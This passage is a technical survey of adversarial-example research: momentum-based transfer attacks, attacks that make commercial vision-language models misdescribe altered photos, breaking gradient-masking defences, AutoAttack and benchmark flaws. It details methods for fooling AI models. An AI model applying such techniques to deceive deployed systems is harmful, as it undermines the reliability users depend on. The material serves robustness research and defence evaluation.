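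*Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) traces the development of attacks on the Segment Anything Model (SAM). Attack-SAM applied PGD to one image and one prompt. Later methods disrupted the image encoder, which processes the image before any prompt is given, or computed a universal perturbation for many images. *Vanish into Thin Air* extends the universal attack to SAM 2, which also segments video. As a defense, *Robust SAM* (2025) adapts only a small share of SAM's parameters to adversarial examples, because adversarial training of the whole model takes a lot of computation and can erase what it had learned.

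Newer models in the SAM series also accept text prompts. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) tested an attack with point, box and text prompts, and the attack was most effective with text. On still images from the SA-CO dataset, mIoU fell from 78.42% to 3.96%. The adversarial examples also worked across different prompts and degraded the performance of other SAM models.

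## 2017 to 2026: Momentum iterative FGSM and attacks on unseen models

An attacker without access to a model's gradients usually relies on transfer from a surrogate. Attacks that fool the surrogate more often usually transfer worse. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3% of the images and iterative FGSM on all of them. The FGSM images also fooled ResNet-152 25.3% of the time, while the iterative ones did so only 16.2% of the time. The group's own method, momentum iterative FGSM, fooled Inception-v3 every time and ResNet-152 on 35.6% of the images.

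### Overfitting to the surrogate

Dong and colleagues compare computing an adversarial example to training a model. The surrogate takes the place of the training data, and transfer corresponds to accuracy on new data. FGSM underfits because it follows a single gradient too far. Iterative FGSM overfits because it follows the surrogate's gradient at every step, which can lead it into a small region that the surrogate misclassifies but other networks do not. Networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries, but they differ in these small regions.

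In line with this account, iterative FGSM's success on unseen networks fell gradually as the researchers raised the number of steps from one to ten. Perturbation size may explain part of the fall. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full L-infinity budget, while iterative FGSM, under the same budget, can move a value up in one step and back down in the next. The iterative perturbation therefore tends to have a smaller L2 norm, and Szegedy and colleagues had already seen that perturbations with larger L2 norms transfer better.

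### Adding up the gradients

Momentum is an old technique for speeding up gradient descent. The optimiser keeps a running sum of past gradients and moves along the sum, which carries it through small bumps. Momentum iterative FGSM starts with $g_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, stops one step with a large gradient from outweighing the others. The step size is $\alpha = \epsilon / T$ for $T$ steps, so no pixel value can change by more than $\epsilon$.

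Suppose the normalised gradients for one pixel value over four steps are +0.4, −0.1, +0.4 and −0.1. (Real entries are far smaller, but only their signs and proportions matter.) With $\mu = 1$, the running sums are 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6. All are positive, so momentum iterative FGSM raises the value at every step, and it ends at the perturbation limit. Iterative FGSM would alternately raise and lower the value, leaving it where it started.

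When the decay factor $\mu$ is 0, the attack is iterative FGSM. When $\mu$ is very large, the first gradient dominates every later sum, so all the steps go in the same direction and the result is FGSM. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 on Inception-v3, and success on unseen networks peaked at around 1, where all past gradients have equal weight.

They also found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it, and argued that this steadiness helps the attack escape poor local maxima. The measurement only weakly supports this, because consecutive momentum sums share most of their terms and would be similar anyway. They also mention a simpler possibility, that steadier steps make the perturbation larger in L2 norm. The worked pixel example shows this effect too.

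### Transfer between ImageNet networks

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the tested networks classified correctly, with a budget of 16, ten steps and $\mu = 1$. Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 are successors to Inception-v3, and Inception-ResNet-v2 also has ResNet-style shortcuts. The last column is for an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training, a defence by Tramèr and colleagues that adds adversarial examples from other, fixed networks to the training data. Each cell gives the percentage success rates of FGSM, iterative FGSM and momentum iterative FGSM.

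| Computed on | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 72.3 / 100 / 100 | 28.2 / 22.8 / 48.8 | 26.2 / 19.9 / 48.0 | 25.3 / 16.2 / 35.6 | 4.8 / 4.1 / 7.8 |
| Inception-v4 | 32.7 / 35.8 / 65.6 | 61.0 / 99.9 / 99.9 | 26.6 / 24.7 / 54.9 | 27.2 / 19.3 / 46.3 | 6.2 / 4.9 / 9.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 32.6 / 37.8 / 69.8 | 28.1 / 20.8 / 62.1 | 55.3 / 99.6 / 99.5 | 25.8 / 22.8 / 50.6 | 7.5 / 5.8 / 15.7 |
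| ResNet-152 | 35.0 / 26.7 / 53.6 | 28.2 / 22.7 / 48.9 | 27.5 / 21.2 / 44.7 | 72.9 / 98.6 / 98.5 | 7.5 / 6.2 / 12.9 |

Adding momentum to iterative FGSM caused almost no drop in its success rate on the surrogate itself, and at least doubled its success rate in ten of the twelve transfers between ordinary networks. Without momentum, iterative FGSM did worse than FGSM in ten of the twelve transfers, and both exceptions had Inception-v3 as the target.

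Attacks computed on any of the surrogates fooled the ensemble-trained network less than 16% of the time. The network was much more vulnerable under an L2 budget, which Dong and colleagues set to the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 16. This budget lets some values change by far more than 16. Under it, momentum examples computed on the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 fooled the ensemble-trained version 58.8% of the time.

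### Several surrogates at once

An image that fools several networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Dong and colleagues therefore attacked a weighted average of the logits of $K$ surrogates,

$$z(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z_k(x)$$

and computed the cross-entropy loss from $z$. An attacker could instead average the networks' probabilities or their losses. To compare the choices, the researchers attacked three networks together and tested the images on the fourth.

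| Unseen network | Iterative FGSM, logits | Momentum, losses | Momentum, probabilities | Momentum, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 72.1 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 87.9 |
| Inception-v4 | 61.0 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 54.4 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 43.5 | 65.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 |

Averaging logits probably works better because confident networks keep their influence. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by 10 in one network's logits and by 1 in another's. The slopes of the two cross-entropy losses are then about 0.00005 and 0.27, so the first network contributes almost nothing to the gradient of the average loss. If the attacker averages the logits instead, there is a single loss, and its slope scales both networks' gradients by the same factor.

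Using more surrogates helped about as much as momentum did. On three of the four targets, iterative FGSM with three surrogates either beat momentum iterative FGSM with the best single surrogate or came within about two points of it.

Attacking six networks for 20 steps raised the momentum method's success rate against the study's three ensemble-trained networks to between 23.3% and 40.3%. For each target, however, those six included the other two ensemble-trained networks, so the attacker had access to models similar to the target. Targeted attacks still mostly failed, even at a perturbation budget of 48. The chosen label transferred to ordinary networks in 11.4% to 17.6% of cases and to ensemble-trained ones in under 1%.

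### The 2017 competition

Google Brain ran a competition at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, between attacks and defences from independent teams. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how teams submitted programs and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. It used 5,000 secret photographs with ImageNet labels, L-infinity budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, and a time limit of 500 seconds per 100 images. The attackers could not query the defences.

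TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University that included Dong, won all three tracks. Its untargeted attack applied the momentum method to the averaged logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained. The attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average across all defences, compared with 77.7% for the second-placed team and 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline.

The team's targeted attack scored 40.2%, about twice the best baseline. Because the team had seen no transfer of targeted examples, it attacked several commonly used networks directly. Some of the defences probably contained those networks, so the score is poor evidence of targeted transfer.

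Ranking entries by average score hid large weaknesses. TSAIL's winning defence, a network trained to remove perturbations before classification, correctly classified 95.3% of adversarial images overall but only 11.8% of those from the attack most effective against it. The defence ranked 24th had the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%. TSAIL's attack fooled the defence most resistant to it on 13.6% of images, while the runner-up attack fooled every defence on at least 34.1%.

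### Later ways to improve transfer

Most later methods keep momentum and change the gradient fed into it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under the same settings. The table gives some of their untargeted results, in per cent, for examples computed on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

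| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 |
| Iterative FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| Momentum iterative FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| Nesterov | 66.5 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 29.7 | 40.8 |
| Variance tuning | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 41.9 |
| Input diversity | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 41.4 |
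| Translation invariance | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 41.7 |
| Feature importance (FIA) | 71.2 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 33.1 | 41.1 |
| Feature-driven (BFA) | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 82.3 | 44.6 |
| Flat maxima (MEF) | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 |
| Random operators (OPS) | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 |

**Input diversity** randomly resizes the image and pads its edges before computing each gradient. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions then fails on the surrogate, so the attack has to find one that still works after resizing and padding.

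**Translation-invariant attacks** seek a perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, but a convolutional network responds in nearly the same way to a slightly shifted image, so the gradient for each copy is roughly the original gradient shifted by the same amount. Averaging these shifted gradients amounts to blurring the original, so the attack computes one gradient and applies a Gaussian blur to it. This hardly helped against ordinary networks in the benchmark, but it raised the momentum attack's success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model.

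**Nesterov's method** computes the gradient at $x_t + \alpha \mu g_t$, roughly where the momentum is about to carry the image, so it can correct the step before taking it. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that this raised the success rate against Inception-v4 from 44.5% to 51.9% for images made using Inception-v3. Their own attack averages the gradients at 11 points along the previous gradient's direction. It reached 72.7% but needed 11 times as many gradient computations.

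These results cannot have come from the look-ahead formula exactly as published. If each gradient has an L1 norm of 1, the entries of the running sum average at most about 1/27,000 in absolute value after ten steps on an image of Inception-v3's size, so the look-ahead point is practically the current image. The experiments presumably divided each gradient by its mean absolute value instead. The difference doesn't affect the original momentum attack, which uses only the sign of the running sum.

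**Variance tuning** samples points around the current image, subtracts the current gradient from their average gradient, and adds the difference as a correction. The attack in effect follows the average slope of the neighbourhood, so small bumps in the surrogate's loss affect it less. MEF develops this idea by looking for a flat maximum, where the loss stays high even after the small shift that lowers it most.

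**Feature-level losses** target a middle layer of the network, because different networks are thought to share more there than in their final scores. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) randomly masks parts of the image several times and averages the gradient with respect to the layer's features. It uses these averages as weights to identify and suppress the features that consistently support the correct label. BFA computes the weights from images along the attack's path, to separate features peculiar to the surrogate from those that other networks probably share.

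OPS, the strongest attack in the table, applies random transformations and random perturbations to the surrogate's input and accumulates the gradients.

### Flaws in how researchers compared transfer

Many papers compared a new attack with weak predecessors. Wang and colleagues found that several attacks published after variance tuning do not beat it. Averaged over all the models in their benchmark, variance tuning succeeded 52.7% of the time, plain momentum 38.3%, and AI-FGTM, which was published after variance tuning, 36.3%. Some papers on input transformations compared their attacks only with ones that do not transform the input, which are easier to beat.

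An improvement over a weak baseline may also shrink when the baseline is stronger. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) proposes an adaptive step size and tests it with adversarial examples computed on a ResNet-34. Adding it to plain momentum raised the attack success rate on seven unseen networks by 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points, but adding it to variance tuning, the stronger baseline, raised the rate by only 0.1 to 0.7 points.

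Comparisons also tend to leave out how much computation each attack needs. Ten steps of momentum iterative FGSM need ten gradients, whereas attacks that average over many transformed copies need several times as many. Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report the amount of computation. Their table compares attacks at the same number of steps but not the same number of gradients, so it doesn't show which attack is best for a given amount of computation.

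The benchmark counts an attack as successful whenever the target's label is wrong, even on images that the target would have misclassified anyway. This probably explains why six attacks of very different strength all score between 39.7% and 41.4% against the adversarially trained network. Most of those errors may have nothing to do with the attack. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by using only images that every network classified correctly. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) used 496 images that all five of its classifiers labelled correctly with high confidence, so that random changes would rarely count as successes. Selecting such images makes attacks look weaker than they would on typical photographs.

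Some studies also passed unrounded pixel values to the target model. Since rounding can undo an attack, Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as ordinary files before testing them. They also warn that newer versions of the standard pretrained ResNets are more robust than older ones, so two papers' results on ResNet-50 may come from different weights.

Despite these reservations, targeted attacks have clearly improved. In 2017, Dong and colleagues thought that targeted examples made with a single surrogate could not transfer between ImageNet networks. The 2026 benchmark includes an attack that learns which image transformations to combine at each step. Using one ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, it made Inception-v3 output the chosen label on 79.4% of images. It succeeded on only 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained network.

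### From convolutional networks to transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and relates them through attention, so it shares little of a convolutional network's structure. Momentum examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ViT on 14.5% of images and the convolutional VGG-16 on 57.9%. Transfer from transformers to convolutional networks is also difficult. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) combined its method with iterative FGSM on four surrogates and raised success on the transformer LeViT-256 from 78.6% to 95.4%, but found much lower rates on convolutional networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports that attacks designed for convolutional networks gave unsatisfactory results when first applied to transformers, and that later attacks took account of the patches and attention.

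The gap can be reduced, since OPS achieved 90.6% on ViT with examples computed on one ResNet-50. Transfer also depends on how the models were trained. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) attacked models that match images with text. Examples computed on the transformer version of CLIP disrupted text retrieval in 83.5% of cases on CLIP's ResNet-101 version, but in only 32.0% on ALBEF, a differently trained model that also uses a vision transformer. Examples computed on ALBEF disrupted retrieval on the CLIP transformer in 62.3% of cases, so transfer between two models can depend heavily on which one the examples are computed on.

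### Commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models write answers to questions about images. The weights of the leading commercial ones are private, so an attacker must rely on transfer or queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, tried to make such models describe one photograph as if it showed another. Most of their surrogates are CLIP image encoders. Their earlier method, M-Attack, takes a random crop of each photograph at every step and makes the surrogates' features for the two crops more similar.

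The gradients of successive steps were almost perpendicular, even when the crops overlapped heavily. A small shift changes which pixels fall into each of a transformer's patches, which changes the gradient. A ResNet-50's gradients stayed consistent under the same shifts, which suggests that the reasoning behind translation invariance holds better for convolutional surrogates. Because transformer gradients vary so much, M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. It also aims at two images similar to the target, as well as the target itself.

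The table gives success rates in per cent for 100 image pairs at a budget of 16 out of 255, with GPT-6.1 Sol judging the answers. The source photographs come from the 2017 competition. The last column adds two surrogates that are not CLIP encoders.

| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 75 |
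| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 99 |

With 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2's rates on the three GPT-6 models were lower, at 52% to 61%. They fell further with smaller budgets, to between 44% and 51% at a budget of 8 and to 20% or less at 4. Changes made with a budget of 16 are sometimes visible, as people who knew that some images were altered picked out 42% of the altered ones.

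*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) still uses older ideas to attack commercial models such as GPT-5.4. It combines input diversity with several surrogate models because direct transfer is less effective on these targets.

Newer models sometimes resist attacks better, but how much better depends on the attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked models whether an altered image and text matched, and one attack succeeded 69.0% of the time on GPT-4.1 nano and 32.9% on GPT-5 nano. On the full GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on every pair Zhao and colleagues tried.

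### Whether momentum still matters

Momentum still greatly improves the transfer of a plain attack from one surrogate model. In the 2026 benchmark, it raised the transfer rate from 17.7% to 37.4% for attacks built on ResNet-50 and tested on Inception-v3. Wang and colleagues use it as the default base for most other kinds of attack.

Momentum's contribution to M-Attack-V2 is much less certain. Removing it lowered success on GPT-6 Luna from 58% to 46% but raised it on GPT-6 Astra from 68% to 70%. The complete attack scored from 58% to 76% on GPT-6 Luna in different experiments with apparently the same settings, so the 12-point drop may be noise.

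Zhao and colleagues also compared update rules on three older models. Sign steps without momentum succeeded on 98% of pairs for GPT-4o, 46% for Claude 3.7 and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding momentum changed these rates to 96%, 57% and 87%. Momentum steadies an attack by averaging gradients over time, but M-Attack-V2 already averages them over crops and surrogates at every step, so momentum probably helps less. Adam, which also uses momentum, did best on all three models, at 99%, 67% and 97%.

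## 2018 to 2026: Testing defences, from single attacks to standard suites

Anyone who proposes a defence has to show that attacks fail against it, so the attacks of 2013 to 2017 soon became the standard tests. But an attack can also fail against a weak defence if it doesn't suit the network, as JSMA did against defensive distillation. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

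An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas a certified defence gives a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. The two bounds were close for one MNIST network that Croce and Hein (2020) tested in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, its certified bound was 93.32%, and its robust accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%. They noted that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. Most of the networks they tested had no certified bound, so the only evidence of robustness was that attacks had failed.

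### Three ways to break a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine uncertified defences accepted at the ICLR conference that year, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. (One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers said they had not intended as a defence.) The researchers found three kinds of "obfuscated gradients", their term for masking that results from a defence's design rather than being learned during training.

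Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards unchanged, but on the backward pass they replaced the encoding with a similar function that has a slope:

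$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/10,\, 0),\, 1)$$

For a pixel of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The first six entries have a slope of 1, so the gradient can pass through them. (Rounding these numbers up recovers the encoding, although the paper states that rounding down does.) Using such a replacement to compute gradients is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For defences that only clean the image, the replacement can be a function that leaves the image unchanged, as Arnab and colleagues had assumed for JPEG compression.

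Thermometer encoding had reportedly given 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by itself and 80% with adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The 30% is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, probably because the network had trained on examples from a weak attack.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One defence resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and padded it to 331 pixels at a random position, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of these combinations, which left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy. They said that attacking many more was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new combinations at every step and averaged their gradients, a technique called expectation over transformation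 (EOT). Accuracy fell to zero, and the network gave every image the label the attackers had chosen.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times in a loop, because the gradient must pass through a very long chain of layers. PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each image more probable before classifying it. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46%, which BPDA reduced to 9%. Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partly broken, works in a similar way and still classified 55% of MNIST images correctly.

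The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The attacks reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network to 47%, consistent with what they had reported.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
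- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each of these should be impossible if the gradient attack is working properly. For instance, an attacker with no limit on the perturbation could replace the whole image. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had shown the second sign before anyone broke it. Examples transferred from another network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

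The list of five signs can reveal gradient masking but cannot rule it out, and Athalye and colleagues warned that it might not cover every case. Even so, other researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs are not a conclusive test (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022).

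### Attacks adapted to each defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after seeing the complete defence. In 2017 almost no papers proposing defences included one, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and greatly reduced the accuracy of every one. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

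One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, deliberately disrupts the gradient. It replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. At a budget of 8/255, this attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 from the reported 13.1% to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%.

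Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and checking how far the logits moved. PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack both produce examples that fail this check, for opposite reasons. PGD keeps raising the loss until the network is unusually confident in the wrong label, while Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the boundary, where a little noise can restore the original label. Tramèr and colleagues looked for an example $x'$ whose logits matched those of a natural image $x_t$ from another class:

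$$\min_{x'} \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The detector's designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. It caught 17% of the new ones, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

Some weaknesses were much simpler. One defence ended by computing $\log(e^{y})$, which equals $y$ mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing that step broke the defence. Another defence gave such random outputs that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

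Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack's step size and loss

A month later, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They meant it as a minimum test for new defences, not a replacement for adaptive attacks. Two of the four are versions of PGD that correct what they saw as its main faults, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

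Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and reduces it when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves it if the step size did not change at the last check and the highest loss has not risen since. After each halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, a form of momentum.

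The second fault is that cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein replaced it with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the same gap that Carlini and Wagner's loss uses. If the denominator used the second-highest logit instead of the third-highest, the ratio would equal −1 for every correctly classified image, and its gradient would be zero.

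Suppose a network gives an image the logits 4, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. A second network is identical except that it multiplies its logits by 100:

| Quantity | Logits 4, 3, 1 | Logits 400, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | first class | first class |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.705 | 1, to within $10^{-43}$ |
| Slope of cross-entropy in the correct logit | −0.295 | about $-4 \times 10^{-44}$ |
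| Gap between the top two logits | 1 | 100 |
| DLR | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The two networks are equally robust, but the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes in the second, whose logits are 100 times larger, as it did with defensive distillation. Under an L-infinity budget, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so small gradient values do no harm until they round to zero. The factor of 100 cancels in the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss for every image, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to the pixels in both networks.

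With cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy across 43 models was 54.8% under the most reliable version of ordinary PGD and 54.0% under APGD. Changing APGD's loss to the DLR lowered the average to 48.5%, so the loss mattered more than the step size. The average was 49.5% with the Carlini and Wagner loss, but that loss did up to 21 points worse than the DLR on individual models.

### Combining four attacks

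AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and once with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which targets the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation instead of the highest loss. It also targets nine classes, to save computation. The fourth, the Square attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, checks the network's scores and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as fooled if any of the four attacks succeeds.

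The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for five CIFAR-10 models at L-infinity budgets of about 8/255. Four of the models come from Mądry and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Pang and colleagues, and the fifth uses k-winners-take-all. The last column gives the robust accuracy originally published for each model.

| Model | Unaltered images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
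|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 | 66.9 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The four attacks give nearly the same results on the Mądry network but widely different results on the others. Using only APGD with cross-entropy would have overstated one model's robustness by 89 points compared with the best single attack. The largest overstatements from the other three attacks were 70 points for Square, 59 for FAB and 12 for APGD with the DLR loss.

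Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than published for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of a figure that the designers had obtained with 180 restarts of a PGD variant.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight change in the network can make them fail. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

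### The same attack in different libraries

Most researchers run attacks from a software library, and the choice of library can matter as much as the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues ran every implementation with its default settings and at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The table shows scores out of 100 for how close the L2 perturbations came to the smallest known ones on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

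| Attack | Best version | Score | Worst version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | Foolbox | 97.4 | ART | 34.2 |
| PGD | ART | 96.1 | DeepRobust | 51.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | AdvLib | 96.0 | TorchAttacks | 65.3 |
| DeepFool | Foolbox | 67.2 | ART | 47.9 |
| FGSM | Foolbox | 45.5 | CleverHans | 44.3 |

No library was best for every attack. ART has the best version of PGD but the worst version of iterative FGSM. FGSM takes only one step, which leaves little room for implementations to differ.

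Some of the differences between implementations come from default settings. With L1 budgets on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9, while ART's version scored about 26. ART's version makes five random starts by default, compared with one in the original, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. With L2 budgets on ImageNet, the original code, which defaults to the cross-entropy loss, scored 36.2, while AdvLib's version, which defaults to the DLR loss, scored 95.9. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that stopped some attacks from finishing.

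Under L-infinity on CIFAR-10, two forms of APGD scored highest, at 97.6 and 97.5. Iterative FGSM was third at 94.6, far ahead of FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack (62.5) and DeepFool, which were all among the five lowest. Carlini and Wagner's attack did much better under L2, where the CleverHans version scored over 95 on three of the five models. The limit on computation also affected the attack's ranking, because its search for $c$ normally takes many more passes.

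One of the models used k-winners-take-all. DeepFool scored about 1 out of 100 on it under L2, and APGD scored up to 95.8. These scores are relative only to other gradient-based attacks, because Cinà and colleagues didn't include gradient-free attacks such as Square, which had done better than any gradient attack on this defence in Croce and Hein's tests.

### What a fixed suite misses

The same defence shows how much a standard suite can overestimate robustness. AutoAttack left an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% robust accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced one to 0.16% at almost the same budget. The two groups may have tested different weights, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from the attacks. In AutoAttack's individual results, Square succeeded more often than the white-box attacks, which is the second of the five signs and a clear warning,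 but the combined score does not show this.

Designers also know in advance which attacks a fixed suite contains. If they keep adjusting a defence until AutoAttack fails, they may unintentionally produce one that resists those four attacks and little else. Athalye and colleagues had compared a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, in that if the defence changes afterwards, the attacker has to account for the new version.

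The public leaderboard RobustBench partly deals with this by listing the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model alongside AutoAttack's result. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposes building the suite by automatic search instead of by hand. The search still chooses among existing attacks, so it would not produce a new one like the logit-matching attack.

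### AI agents that attack defences

Carlini and Tramèr both concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but they later helped build a benchmark that tests whether language models can carry them out. Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 research papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. They could get only 46 of these to run, mostly because the software for the rest was outdated or poorly documented. The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, and the researchers added 24 tidier ones from a self-study course.

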